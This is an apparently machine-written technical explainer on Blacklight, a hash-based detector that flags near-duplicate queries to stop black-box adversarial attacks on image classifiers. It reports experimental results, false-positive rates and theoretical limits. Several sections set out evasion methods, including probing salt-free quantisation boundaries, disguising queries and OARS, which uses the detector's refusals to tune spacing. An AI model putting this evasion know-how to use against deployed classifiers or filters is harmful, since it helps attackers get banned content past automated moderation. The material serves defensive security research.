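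Blacklight can easily match the NES attack's probes, which change pixels by about a quarter of a brightness step. Each of the attack's main steps changes them by about two and a half brightness steps, so the first request afterwards could go unflagged, but the probes that follow would match one another.

Without the rounding, Blacklight would miss even the probes. If q were 1, a quarter-step shift would change about a quarter of the levels and leave only 0.3% of the windows unchanged. Li measured this effect on 10,000 pairs of attack requests and 10,000 pairs of ordinary images. As q increased towards 50, the share of matching hashes rose towards 100% for the attack requests but stayed low for ordinary images.

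Large changes to a small area have much less effect. Completely repainting a square of 6 × 6 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image affects 18 consecutive values in each of six rows, and each run of 18 overlaps 37 windows. At most 222 windows change, which leaves about 46 matches. Moving 100 well-spaced values to a different level changes 2,000 windows and leaves only about 17 matches.

Blacklight can therefore match a picture to a copy with a sticker on it but miss a copy that is slightly brighter. Chen and colleagues had trained their encoder to tolerate brightening and shifts. Blacklight lacks that tolerance, but in return it runs faster and matches fewer ordinary images that just look alike.

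### What the two salts protect

Without the salt image, the boundaries between levels would be at the same colour values (50, 100, 150 and so on) in every picture, so an attacker could find them by experiment. Li and colleagues describe an attack that sends an image, then a slightly altered copy, and checks whether the detector rejects the copy. By repeating this in a binary search, the attacker estimates q, the window length w and the positions of the boundaries. The attacker can then pick values spread across the image that are just below or above a boundary, and change many windows by moving each value only a step or two.

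The salt image gives each position its own hidden offset, so the attacker can't tell which values are near a boundary. Moving a value by the full 50 steps always changes its level, but such large changes make the model's answers less useful for the search. In Li and colleagues' tests, this attack succeeded in up to 25% of attempts without the salt image and in none with it.

The hash salt hides which windows are in the fingerprint. SHA-3 is public, so without the salt, an attacker who knew the rounded levels could calculate all 3,053 hashes and see which 50 were in the fingerprint. Changing 25 of those windows would leave at most 25 of the original matches, one fewer than a flag requires. This would take at most 25 altered values, while an attacker who didn't know which windows were in the fingerprint would have to change about half of all the windows, which takes 75 or more. The salt image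 already makes the rounded levels hard to calculate, so the hash salt is a second safeguard.

The operator cannot change either salt while keeping the stored fingerprints, because the same image would then produce different hashes. The operator can replace both salts when clearing the store every day or two.

The salt image also makes Blacklight worse at recognising shifted pictures. In document fingerprinting, a copied paragraph produces the same hashes wherever it appears. Without a salt image, Blacklight would similarly recognise much of a picture moved sideways by one pixel. With it, each value is combined with a different offset after the move, so nearly all the hashes change. An attacker could exploit this by shifting each request slightly, but shifts of up to three pixels in each direction allow only 49 positions, so an attack with thousands of requests would have to reuse positions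 many times.

### Choosing the settings

Li and colleagues used almost the same settings for four image datasets: CIFAR-10, ImageNet, MNIST (handwritten digits) and GTSRB (traffic signs). They also varied each setting to see how it affected detection coverage and false positives.

| Setting | Default | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation step, q | 50 | Higher coverage up to about 50, then little gain for most attacks; more false positives near 100 |
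| Window length, w | 20 (50 for MNIST and ImageNet) | Fewer false positives but lower coverage |
| Sliding step, p | 1 | Fewer hashes to compute, with little effect on accuracy |
| Fingerprint size, S | 50 | More storage and more look-ups; values below about 20 noticeably increase false positives |
| Threshold, T | 25 | Fewer false positives but less tolerance for changes |

A longer window is more sensitive because a change to any one of its levels changes the whole window. If every colour value changed by one brightness step, about 15 matches would be expected with w = 50, compared with 31 with w = 20. Li therefore recommends the shortest window that keeps false positives acceptably low.

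MNIST needs a longer window because its digits have large black backgrounds. Two pictures of different digits have identical windows wherever both are black, and the windows stay identical after salting because the salt image adds the same offsets to both. A window of 50 values covers nearly two rows of a 28-pixel-wide image, so it is more likely to include part of a digit. Blacklight also uses 50 for ImageNet, because its pictures are larger.

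Li suggests setting the threshold T by calculating the full sets of hashes for the model's training images and finding the smallest difference between any two sets. The bound then gives the values of T that would keep false positives below a chosen limit for images like these.

### Storage and running time

Each SHA-3 hash takes 32 bytes, so a fingerprint of 50 hashes takes 1.6 KB. Li and colleagues put the storage for a million requests at about 2 GB. For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the fingerprint is about a hundredth of the size of the raw colour values. The saving is much smaller for CIFAR-10, where the raw image takes only 3 KB. The 2019 detector's vectors of 256 numbers would need even less space, about 1 KB each at four bytes per number, so Blacklight's main advantage is the speed of its look-ups.

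With a million stored requests, Blacklight took 4 to 8 milliseconds to check a CIFAR-10 image on a desktop computer with an Intel i7 processor. The 2019 detector took 12 seconds on the same machine, at least 1,500 times as long. Blacklight added 8% to 16% to the model's running time.

Blacklight's running time barely increased as the store grew, because it makes 50 look-ups however many requests are stored. Li and colleagues describe the average running time as constant but leave a full analysis of the matching method to future work. Running time could rise if many stored requests shared the same hashes, since Blacklight would have to search longer lists. A long attack could create such lists by filling the store with near-duplicates. The operator could limit the work by stopping the count as soon as any earlier request reached 26 matches.

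Computing the hashes took 99% of the running time, so the size of the image affects speed much more than the size of the store. At the default settings, an ImageNet picture has 150,479 windows, about 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. Moving the hashing to a graphics card made Blacklight about 20 times faster, which cut a check to 0.4 milliseconds for CIFAR-10 and 20 milliseconds for ImageNet. This implies that an ImageNet check takes about 400 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, which many services would find too slow. The operator can also reduce the hashing by moving the window further each time, and a sliding step of 25 leaves about 6,020 windows in an ImageNet picture.

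By these figures, a service receiving Facebook's 300 million images a day would need about 480 GB of storage for each day's fingerprints. It would receive nearly 3,500 images per second on average. Hashing them at 20 milliseconds each would require about 70 graphics cards, if each card handled one image at a time and the service kept the default sliding step. The machines running those cards would also all have to use the same fingerprint store.

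## What Blacklight's own experiments showed

In *Blacklight*, Li and colleagues first ran eight published attacks, unmodified, against their system, and all eight failed. They then tried several ways of evading the system. The results of these evasion tests are harder to interpret because many of the tests recorded only whether Blacklight detected an attack at some point, not whether it stopped the attack.

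### Eight attacks on four classifiers

The targets were classifiers for MNIST, GTSRB, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Li and colleagues ran each attack 1,000 times per classifier, or 500 times on ImageNet, where attacks take more computing power. Each run started from a random test image and aimed for a random wrong label. It ended when the attack succeeded or reached 100,000 requests.

The perturbation budget was 0.05 on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. Three attacks used the L∞ distance, and the other five used a normalised L2 distance, which is the square root of the average squared change. Researchers usually allow 0.03 or less when the attacker has full access to the model, but many of the black-box attacks failed at 0.03 even without a defence. On MNIST, the L∞ attacks needed a budget of 0.1.

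NES ran in two versions, one using probabilities and one using only labels. ECO also uses probabilities, but it searches a discrete set of changes instead of estimating a gradient. QEBA and Policy-Driven are variants of HopSkipJump. QEBA estimates only the most important part of the gradient, and Policy-Driven trains a neural network to suggest promising directions. The ranges below cover the four classifiers.

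| Attack | Success without Blacklight | Average requests before detection | Detection coverage | Success with Blacklight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, probabilities | 45–100% | 2 | 98.3–99.5% | 0% |
| NES, labels only | 1–89% | 2–3 | 98.0–99.0% | 0% |
| ECO | 43–93% | 2 | 99.4–100% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 59–100% | 5–7 | 97.1–98.7% | 0% |
| QEBA | 92–100% | 6–8 | 96.9–99.5% | 0% |
| Policy-Driven | 74–100% | 5–8 | 97.3–99.1% | 0% |
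| SurFree | 84–100% | 7–8 | 96.8–98.3% | 0% |
| Boundary | 21–95% | 18–42 | 64.2–95.1% | 0% |

Blacklight flagged at least one request in every run, with settings that flagged under 0.1% of ordinary test images. The zeros in the last column are most informative for CIFAR-10, where every attack succeeded in at least 89% of runs without a defence. They are much less informative for label-only NES on MNIST, which succeeded in only 1% of runs even without a defence. If an attack fails in all 1,000 runs, its true success rate is very probably below 0.3%, but only for the same attack run in the same way.

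Feng and colleagues later confirmed the 0% success rate for six unmodified attacks, using 100 images each from CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of celebrity portraits. They ended each attack at the first refused request, and they say the original experiments did the same. *Blacklight*, however, describes persistent attackers who keep sending requests after a refusal. Under the stopping rule, an attack fails if Blacklight refuses any of its requests, whereas an attacker who continues still receives some answers.

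A ninth attack, Sparse-RS, looks for a universal patch, a small pattern that causes misclassification when pasted onto many different pictures. It succeeded in 11% to 55% of runs without Blacklight and in none with it. Coverage was at least 97.6%. This fits Blacklight's design, because changing a small area leaves most of an image's hashes unchanged. Li and colleagues still call for more testing, because Sparse-RS was the only attack of its kind they knew of.

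### Why Boundary takes longer to catch

Boundary starts from a picture of the target class and moves towards the original in steps proportional to the remaining distance, so its early requests are far apart. Two CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes might have a normalised L2 distance of 0.3, or about 76 brightness steps per colour value. Moving 5% of that distance changes a typical value by about four steps. By the estimates in the previous section, that leaves around 8 matching hashes out of 50. Once the distance has shrunk to 0.05, the same 5% move changes a typical value by about 0.6 steps and leaves around 37 matches, well above the threshold of 25.

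Li and colleagues also attribute the late detection to Boundary's slow convergence, which makes the near-duplicates come later. They tested this by letting the attack run for a million requests. Coverage rose from about 64% to between 70% and 76% on the three smaller tasks, and from 95% to 97% on ImageNet. The attack still never succeeded against Blacklight, although without a defence it succeeded in 26% to 96% of runs, depending on the task.

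With the original limit, the Boundary attack averaged about 85,000 requests on MNIST and 67,000 on ImageNet, yet coverage was much lower on MNIST, so the length of the attack doesn't fully explain the differences in coverage.

### What a refusal takes from the attacker

Li and colleagues chose to refuse flagged requests rather than ban accounts or send misleading answers. Misleading answers would be especially hard to design for a model with two classes, because anyone who recognises a false answer also knows the true one. Refusal avoids that problem but depends on Blacklight flagging a large share of an attack's requests.

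The number of refusals alone doesn't explain why the attacks failed. On CIFAR-10, Blacklight flagged 97.1% of HopSkipJump's requests. If that share held for all 100,000 requests, the attacker would still get 2,900 answers, more than twice the 1,205 it needed on average without a defence. Boundary would get about 35,600, compared with the 6,082 it normally needed.

Blacklight rejects the requests whose answers the attacker most needs. HopSkipJump estimates a direction by comparing the labels of a hundred or more closely spaced probes. Blacklight may answer the first request in such a cluster, but it rejects the others, so the attacker collects labels from scattered points and learns little about the decision boundary near any of them. The Boundary attack gets answers while it is taking large steps, until it needs to make fine adjustments.

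Refusing requests can also block the finished adversarial example, which usually resembles the requests that led to it. This protection ends when the operator clears the stored requests, and an attacker who has already found a working example can then submit it.

### Disguising the requests

Li and colleagues ran the evasion tests with five of the eight attacks: both versions of NES, Boundary, ECO and HopSkipJump. They first altered every request before sending it, either by adding random noise or by shifting and enlarging the picture by up to 10% and rotating it by up to 10 degrees. The table gives the success rates on CIFAR-10 without Blacklight, from 20 runs per setting. The noise levels are standard deviations on the scale from 0 to 1.

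| Attack | Noise 0.0001 | Noise 0.0005 | Noise 0.005 | Noise 0.05 | Shift, rotation and zoom combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES, probabilities | 85% | 80% | 15% | 0% | 60% |
| NES, labels only | 25% | 20% | 15% | 0% | 20% |
| ECO | 85% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HopSkipJump | 95% | 20% | 5% | 0% | 15% |
| Boundary | 90% | 90% | 85% | 0% | 90% |

Noise disrupted most of the attacks at levels far too low to hide them from Blacklight. Noise of 0.0005 changes a colour value by about an eighth of a brightness step, which is far too little to affect many hashes, but it cut HopSkipJump's success rate to 20%. HopSkipJump's probes are so similar that even this little noise obscures the differences between them.

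Blacklight detected every disguised attack that would have succeeded without it, but an attack counted as detected if even one of its requests was flagged. By the previous section's estimates, the fingerprints of two copies of an image, each with noise of 0.005 added, would share about 25 hashes on average, one fewer than a flag requires. Many such pairs could go unflagged, but an attack with thousands of requests would almost certainly produce at least one match. Without a defence, Boundary still succeeded in 85% of runs at this noise level. For that combination, the detection rate alone is not enough to tell whether refusing flagged requests would have stopped the attack.

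Feng and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence by applying the combined shift, rotation and zoom to six attacks on CIFAR-10 with Blacklight running. They again ended each attack at the first refusal. Five of the attacks succeeded in at most 1% of attempts, including Boundary at 0%. Square, for which any wrong label was enough, succeeded in 33% of attempts after an average of two requests, which gave Blacklight almost nothing to compare.

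Attackers can also spread out their requests by taking larger steps. Li and colleagues increased the learning rate, which controls the difference between neighbouring requests, more than a thousandfold for NES and up to a millionfold for HopSkipJump. The attacks' success rate fell to 0% for NES and 15% for HopSkipJump, and Blacklight still detected every attack.

### Allowing larger changes to the picture

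A larger perturbation budget lets an attack finish earlier, before it has made many small adjustments. In 20 runs per setting on CIFAR-10, Blacklight detected every NES and ECO attack as the budget rose from 0.05 to 0.2. It began to miss some Boundary and HopSkipJump attacks at 0.15.

| Attack and threshold | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.1 | Budget 0.15 | Budget 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary, T = 25 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 40% |
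| Boundary, T = 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| HopSkipJump, T = 25 | 100% | 100% | 55% | 40% |
| HopSkipJump, T = 15 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 40% |

Lowering the threshold T from 25 matching hashes to 15 restored most of the detections, but not for HopSkipJump at the largest budget. It also raised the false positive rate from 0.0% to 0.74%.

Li argues in the dissertation that budgets this large are unreasonable. If two ordinary pictures from different classes are averaged, the model can't give the blend both labels, so it misclassifies the blend relative to at least one picture. If the blend is also within the budget, it counts as an adversarial example, even though finding it took no search. For example, a ship and a car from CIFAR-10 were 0.298 apart. Their average was 0.149 from the ship, and the model labelled it a car. A significant share of the 50,000 random pairs that Li measured on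 each task were no more than 0.3 apart, so a budget of 0.15 would admit many such blends.

The argument shows that a budget of 0.15 is too loose for studying small, inconspicuous changes, but larger changes could still do harm in practice. Someone trying to get a banned picture past an automatic filter may not mind visible damage if people can still recognise the picture. Blacklight would offer less protection here, and the attacker might succeed with a single blended image, without a search that Blacklight could detect.

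### Attackers who know the settings

Li and colleagues designed their strongest evasion method for an attacker who knows the quantisation step q, the window length w and the sliding step p, but not the two salts. This attacker can change all the hashes, whatever the salts, by moving at least one value in every window by a full quantisation step.

The change must also differ from the changes in earlier requests, or the altered requests could match each other. The attacker therefore works through a list of patterns, starting with those that alter the fewest values, and repeats the chosen pattern across the whole image. With i altered values in each group of w, and a choice of moving each one up or down, the number of patterns is

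2^i · C(w, i)

For CIFAR-10, where w is 20, there are 40 patterns with one altered value, 760 with two, 9,120 with three and 77,520 with four. Together they cover 87,440 requests, so an attacker who sends 100,000 must eventually alter five values in every 20.

These requests got past Blacklight, but none of the attacks tested (Boundary, ECO and HopSkipJump) made progress, because the disguise was too large. Moving one value in 20 by 50 brightness steps already produces a normalised L2 distance of 0.044, almost the whole perturbation budget. When HopSkipJump's current point is 0.05 from the original picture, its probes are only about 0.000016 from that point. The disguise is more than 2,000 times as large and differs from one request to the next, so the labels mostly reflect the disguise.

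Li and colleagues also tested an attacker who didn't know the settings, altering 5, 10 or 15 values in every 20 while staying within the budget. Coverage fell to 78%, but the attacks still never succeeded.

The 2020 preprint of *Blacklight* tested an earlier version of the full-knowledge attack, in which the alterations accumulated. On CIFAR-10, they exceeded the budget after 23 requests if no hashes were allowed to match, and after 533 if up to 25 could match. Some attacks finish in fewer than 533 requests, so the second result is less reassuring. Exceeding the budget before the final request doesn't by itself defeat an attack, so the loss of useful answers is the more important obstacle.

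### Attacks that need fewer requests

An attacker can send fewer near-duplicate requests by starting with an input that is closer to fooling the target. Hybrid attacks do this by building an adversarial example on a substitute model, then improving it by querying the target. Two such attacks, each run 100 times on CIFAR-10, needed 1,240 and 1,473 requests on average. Blacklight flagged about 99% of these requests and detected both attacks after two.

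To imitate hypothetical attacks that need far fewer requests, Li and colleagues also took evenly spaced requests from recorded attacks on CIFAR-10 and discarded the rest. With 500 requests left, Blacklight detected all five attacks every time. With 50 left, it detected Boundary in 89% of cases and the other four in all cases. With ten left, detection fell to 48% for Boundary and 31% for label-only NES, but stayed above 90% for the other three.

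Removing most of the requests makes the remaining ones less alike, so the test is a fair challenge for the detector. However, the shortened sequences are not working attacks. A new attack that needed only 50 requests might use very different ones, perhaps without returning to the same small region. The test shows that Blacklight can detect familiar attacks from a sparse sample of their requests, which is useful but narrower than detecting any attack of that length.

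A second simulation gave the attacker perfect gradients. The researchers ran two standard attacks with full access to the model and counted each gradient calculation as one request. Carlini and Wagner's attack finished after an average of 6.3 requests, and Blacklight detected it every time. Projected gradient descent, which takes a step along the gradient and then clips the result to the budget, needed 3.1 requests. Blacklight detected 81% of these attempts, and the other 19% would have succeeded without any request being refused.

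### Waiting for the store to clear

An attacker can stop after each refusal and resume once the operator clears the store. Li and colleagues simulated this 100 times for each of the five attacks on CIFAR-10. The table assumes the operator clears the store every 24 hours.

| Attack | Average requests | Average resets | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 1,121 | 1,092 | 3 years |
| Boundary | 6,160 | 2,285 | 6 years |
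| NES, probabilities | 12,695 | 11,471 | 31 years |
| ECO | 16,591 | 16,590 | 45 years |
| NES, labels only | 67,099 | 65,837 | 180 years |

HopSkipJump gained barely one useful request per day, because almost every further request matched the one before it. Extra accounts wouldn't help, since all customers share the store. The attacker could work on many pictures at once, but each would still take about three years. By then the operator would probably have replaced the model, which could move the decision boundary the attacker had been mapping.

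However, the attacker's wait depends on how many requests the attack needs. Feng and colleagues report that the Square attack can finish in 2 to 120 requests when any wrong label will do. At one request per day, even 120 requests would take only four months. Keeping fingerprints for longer would increase the wait, but it would require more storage and give ordinary pictures more chances to match a stored one.

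### An attack without near-duplicates

All of these evasion tests kept an existing attack's search procedure but disguised, enlarged, thinned out or delayed its requests. None built a new search procedure around dissimilar requests. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Blacklight is "not future-proof", because an attack that avoided highly similar requests would evade it.

The experiments also combined Blacklight with ensemble adversarial training, the proposed defence against substitute-model attacks, on CIFAR-10. The protected system used three different networks trained on adversarial examples. One established substitute-model attack never succeeded against it, and Blacklight detected query-based attacks as accurately as it did alone. This is limited evidence for the combined defence because it covers only one substitute-model attack and one small-image task.

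The warning about future attacks proved correct within a year, when Feng and colleagues used Blacklight's refusals to work out how far apart requests had to be to avoid detection. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* later described a modified Boundary attack that evades Blacklight without many test requests.

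## False alarms from ordinary near-duplicate requests

Customers often send near-duplicate requests for innocent reasons, which a detector can't identify from the match alone. If it refuses these requests, it denies answers to people who have done nothing wrong.

### Which honest requests match

A phone app may resend a picture when the connection drops. Thousands of people may upload the same news photograph on the same day, and some will crop it or add a caption first. A security camera sends the same view all day, and a service that checks videos may classify dozens of frames from one second of footage.

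Blacklight always flags an exact copy and usually flags a copy with a small added caption, but it rarely flags a resized or noticeably brighter copy, or frames from a moving handheld camera.

Fixed cameras are more likely to cause false alarms. Suppose a person walks into view and covers 30% of the picture. If the background stays exactly the same, over 60% of the windows that Blacklight hashes are unchanged. The fingerprints of the frames before and after the person appears then share nearly 30 hashes, and 26 are enough for a flag. Random noise from the camera sensor would break some of these matches, but video compression often copies unchanged areas exactly from one frame to the next.

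### Blacklight's measured rates

In *Blacklight*, Li and colleagues measured false positives on several collections of ordinary images, using the default threshold of T = 25.

| Images sent as requests | False positive rate |
|---|---|
| Test sets of the four classification tasks | under 0.1% |
| One million random ImageNet training images | 0.37% |
| Flickr pictures found with the same search word | 0.37% on average |
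| Frames from YouTube face videos | 1.74% |

Blacklight's store was never cleared during the ImageNet test, so the last images were compared with almost a million earlier ones. The Flickr test used 80,000 pictures for each of 20 randomly chosen ImageNet labels, and the false-alarm rate ranged from 0.03% for "fly" to 1.01% for "snail". Another test used video frames of 1,283 celebrities from YouTube Faces, a collection made for face recognition research.

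These rates are low for such similar material, but they leave out exact copies. Before the Flickr and video tests, Li and colleagues removed images that matched another pixel for pixel. Blacklight would have flagged all but the first image in each identical set. The average Flickr search contained 1,036 of the removed images, and the search for "toaster" contained 3,298. Counting them as false alarms would raise the Flickr average from 0.37% to more than 1.6%, and the rate for "toaster" from 0.37% to over 4%. In the video test, the team removed 33,227 of 587,137 frames. Including those would raise the rate from 1.74% to about 7.3%.

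### Answering exact repeats

Leaving out exact copies is reasonable if the service handles them separately. When a model always gives the same answer to the same image, an attacker learns nothing from sending it again. The operator can store a cryptographic hash of each whole image with the model's answer, and return that answer if the same image arrives again. This adds little more than 32 bytes per request. Returning the stored answer also protects privacy, because refusing a picture that a customer has never sent before would reveal that someone else submitted it recently. If Blacklight refused the image the first time, the service has no answer to return and should refuse it again.

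This exception does help an attacker who has found a working adversarial example. The search ends when the model misclassifies a request, so the service has already answered that request once. Blacklight would normally refuse the same image until the operator cleared the store, but a service that repeats stored answers would repeat the mistake. This could help someone post one banned picture from many accounts.

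Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AdvQDet*, suggest returning stored answers for near-duplicates too. Their detector uses a trained encoder to compare images, and a flagged request gets the same answer as the earlier request it matched. The attacker learns nothing new, and an innocent customer will often get a correct answer instead of a refusal. However, Ali and colleagues point out that the customer gets a wrong answer if the detector matches pictures from different classes. They also note that Wang and colleagues did not report a false positive rate, so it is unclear how often this would happen. With a fixed camera, for example, a frame that shows a person in the street might get the answer for an empty street, whereas a refusal would at least show that the service hadn't classified the picture.

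### Video frames in other tests

Li and colleagues also tried dhash, an ordinary perceptual hash, on their Flickr and video collections. It shrinks a picture to a small greyscale grid and records whether each cell is brighter than its neighbour. It flagged over 10% of the Flickr pictures and 67% of the video frames. The grid keeps only the broad pattern of light and dark, which barely changes between frames or between similar shots of one object.

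In *Query Provenance Analysis*, a different team (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a much higher false positive rate for Blacklight on YouTube Faces. They chose 100 videos at random, sent every frame as a request and repeated the test ten times. Blacklight flagged 31.68% of the frames, and PIHA, a later detector that uses its own perceptual hash, flagged 23.66%.

Exact copies explain only part of the gap between 1.74% and 31.68%, since including them raises the lower figure to 7.3%. Differences in how the teams prepared the frames may explain some of the rest. Cropping each frame around a moving face shifts the background, which changes most of Blacklight's hashes, while a whole frame keeps a still background in place. If that is the reason, a service that receives whole frames should expect a rate closer to 31.68%.

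*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* found even more false alarms with fixed cameras, in a test of 100 sequences of 50 successive stills. Blacklight flagged all 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings. These figures count whole sequences, so they aren't directly comparable with the share of individual frames flagged. A version of Blacklight tuned with a smaller quantisation step flagged none of the camera sequences. But it detected only 53 of 100 attack sequences on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet, while the default version detected all of them.

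### What the rates mean for a large service

Facebook's figure of 300 million images a day dates from 2012, so it isn't an extreme case. At that volume, a false positive rate of 0.1% would mean 300,000 wrong refusals a day, 0.37% would mean 1.1 million and 1.74% would mean about 5.2 million. Lowering the threshold T from 25 to 15 to catch attackers who space out their requests would mean 2.2 million wrong refusals a day, at the 0.74% rate measured on CIFAR-10.

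The rates could also rise as the store grows. Li and colleagues compared each image with at most a million others, but this service would store 300 million fingerprints in a day. If customers' pictures were random draws from one huge collection, the chance of finding a lookalike would at first grow roughly in proportion to the size of the store, so the 0.37% measured with a million images would become about 3.7% with ten million. Real uploads aren't random draws, so this is only a rough guide, but an operator can't assume the rate will stay at 0.37%. Matches between frames of the same video depend much less on the size of the store.

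An average also doesn't show how unevenly refusals are spread across customers. Someone who uploads holiday photos may never have a request refused, while the owner of a fixed camera may have most of theirs refused. Refusing the camera's owner that often would amount to a ban, which Li and colleagues wanted to avoid imposing on innocent customers.

### Why most flags can be false

The false positive rate doesn't tell an operator how likely it is that a flagged request belongs to an attack. Bayes' rule gives this as

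P(attack | flag) = c·r / (c·r + f·(1 − r))

Here r is the share of all requests that belong to attacks, c is the detection coverage and f is the false positive rate.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 requests belongs to an attack, though the true share will differ between services. Out of 300 million requests a day, 30,000 would then come from attackers, enough for about 25 HopSkipJump attacks of the average length that Li and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10. With 97% coverage, the detector would flag 29,100 of these requests. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would also flag 299,970 honest ones, so only 8.8% of its flags would be correct.

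The table shows the share of flags that would be correct under other assumptions, again with 97% coverage.

| Share of requests that belong to attacks | False positive rate 0.1% | False positive rate 0.37% | False positive rate 1.74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 73% | 36% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8.8% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.03% | 0.006% |

Li, Zhang and colleagues measured the proportion of false flags in a simulated stream where 1 in 100 requests belonged to an attack. On ImageNet, Blacklight's false positive rate was 0.14% in the tests of two attacks, HopSkipJump and Boundary. In the HopSkipJump test, it flagged 95% of the attack requests, and 87% of its flags were correct. In the Boundary test, which they ran without a target label, it flagged only 3% of the attack requests, and 18% of its flags were correct. The proportion of false flags therefore depends on how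 many attack requests the detector misses, as well as on how many ordinary ones it flags.

A single flag may justify refusing one request, but it is weak evidence for banning a customer. Many flags from the same customer are stronger evidence, although a fixed camera also produces many flags. Some later detectors therefore also check the model's outputs before treating a run of similar images as an attack.

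### A formal limit on detection

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives limits on how well a detector can separate attacks from ordinary requests. It defines the detection rate as the chance that the detector matches an attacker's probe to the picture it came from, and the false positive rate as the chance that the detector matches two ordinary pictures. The attacker makes a probe by adding random noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation β to every colour value, much as the NES attack does.

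They begin with a toy detector that rounds each colour value to the nearest whole number and flags a request only if every rounded value matches. Each ordinary picture comes from its own normal distribution, centred on a different set of whole numbers, so ordinary pictures rarely round to the same values. The model counts a false positive whenever a picture strays out of its own rounding interval. For a picture with just one colour value, the limit is

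detection rate ≤ 1 − (2 − 2Φ(0.5/β)) · (1 − false positive rate)

Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z. The bracket containing Φ is the chance that noise pushes a value from the centre of its interval past either edge. The centre is the best starting point for the defender because it is furthest from the nearest edge.

With a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detection rate can be at most 95% for β = 0.25, 68% for β = 0.5 and 38% for β = 1. Allowing more false positives raises these limits only slightly. At β = 0.5, increasing the false positive rate to 10% raises the limit from 68% to 71%.

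For pictures with d colour values, Hooda and colleagues raise the bracket containing Φ to the power d. This gives a valid but very loose limit, because it uses the chance that every value leaves its interval, when one is enough to prevent an exact match. The chance that at least one leaves is 1 − (2Φ(0.5/β) − 1)^d. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and β = 0.25, this is practically 100%, so the toy detector would miss almost every probe. Blacklight avoids this problem by accepting partial matches.

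### Which feature extractors can do better

The more general result covers any feature extractor H that changes distances by a limited factor:

K_L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ K_U · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

The distance between two pictures' features is thus between K_L and K_U times the distance between the pictures. The detector flags a request if its features are within a threshold τ of an earlier request's features.

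The proof combines two facts about τ. To match a probe with noise δ, the detector needs K_L · ‖δ‖ to be no larger than τ, so the noise can have a length of at most τ / K_L. But the detector also matches any two ordinary pictures that are less than τ / K_U apart, so a low false positive rate restricts τ. If M is the average distance between ordinary pictures, Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can far exceed its average, shows that τ can be at most K_U · M / (1 − false positive rate). Putting these together gives

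detection rate ≤ P(‖δ‖ ≤ R), where R = (K_U / K_L) · M / (1 − false positive rate)

Larger noise lowers this limit, because more probes fall outside the radius R. A larger ratio K_U / K_L raises it. A good extractor needs a high ratio to shrink the small differences between an attacker's requests while preserving or stretching the differences between ordinary pictures. However, a high ratio does not guarantee good detection, because an extractor that did the opposite could have the same ratio and would perform terribly.

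The limit is too loose to predict how real detectors perform. Unrelated CIFAR-10 pictures are often about 0.3 apart in normalised L2 distance. If K_U / K_L is 1, the limit stays close to 100% until β reaches about 0.3, which is 300 times the noise that NES normally uses. The theorem also covers only one pair of ordinary pictures at a time, whereas a service compares each request with every request it has stored. It doesn't strictly apply to Blacklight either, because a tiny change can alter a hash and two different pictures can produce identical fingerprints.

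Hooda and colleagues tested Blacklight and PIHA on random samples of up to a million images from ImageNet and from TinyImages, the larger collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. At every noise level, thresholds that caught more probes also flagged more ordinary pictures. Larger noise made this trade-off worse, and on ImageNet both detectors performed poorly once β exceeded 0.01. But larger noise also made the attacker's gradient estimates less effective at increasing the model's error.

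Hooda and colleagues measured how much each extractor stretched or shrank the distance between an ImageNet picture and a noisy copy, using 10,000 pairs. The factor varied more for PIHA, which suggests a higher K_U / K_L, and PIHA also detected more probes at the same false positive rate. That fits the theorem, but they compared only two detectors. The noisy copies also don't show how either extractor handles the differences between ordinary pictures, which determine the false positives.

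The average distance M depends on the customers, so a detector that works well for a photo-sharing site may be unsuitable for a security company. Chen et al. and the 2020 preprint of *Blacklight* both use training images to set the threshold, but an operator whose customers send video or camera stills would need to use real requests instead. Even then, two frames from a fixed camera that differ only by sensor noise can be as close together as two of an attacker's probes, in which case no similarity threshold will separate them.

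## Attacks that learn from the detector's refusals

Blacklight refuses a request if it is too similar to an earlier one, so the attacker learns from each reply whether the request was different enough. Feng and colleagues realised that an attacker can use these replies to find out how far apart requests need to be, and then keep them just beyond that distance. In their 2023 experiments, this raised the NES attack's success rate against Blacklight on CIFAR-10 from 0% to 99%.

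### What a refusal reveals

Feng and colleagues call their method Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS). In computer science, an oracle is anything that answers a particular kind of question on demand. Here the oracle is the detector, and the question is whether a request is too close to an earlier one. Rejection sampling means drawing candidates at random and keeping only those that meet a condition.

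The attacker wants requests that are as close together as the detector allows, because closer requests usually give a more accurate picture of the model. The attacker doesn't know the limit but can estimate it with test requests, since refusals become rarer as requests spread out. If the detector refuses most of the test requests, they are too close together, and if it refuses hardly any, the attacker may be able to move them closer. Once the spacing is about right, the attacker runs an ordinary attack with it and replaces any refused request with another random one of the same kind. Feng and colleagues call finding the spacing "adapting" and replacing refused requests "resampling".

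They applied the idea to each of the operations that query-based attacks share. Adapted attacks place the probes for a gradient estimate further from the current image, take longer steps, and stop searching for the decision boundary before their requests get too close together. Some attacks, such as HopSkipJump, use all three operations, while Square only takes steps.

The attacker doesn't need to know which detector the service uses, or even whether it has one. Feng and colleagues used the same settings against every detector, though they assumed that the share of refusals falls steadily when requests become less similar, as one would expect from a detector that compares pairs of images.

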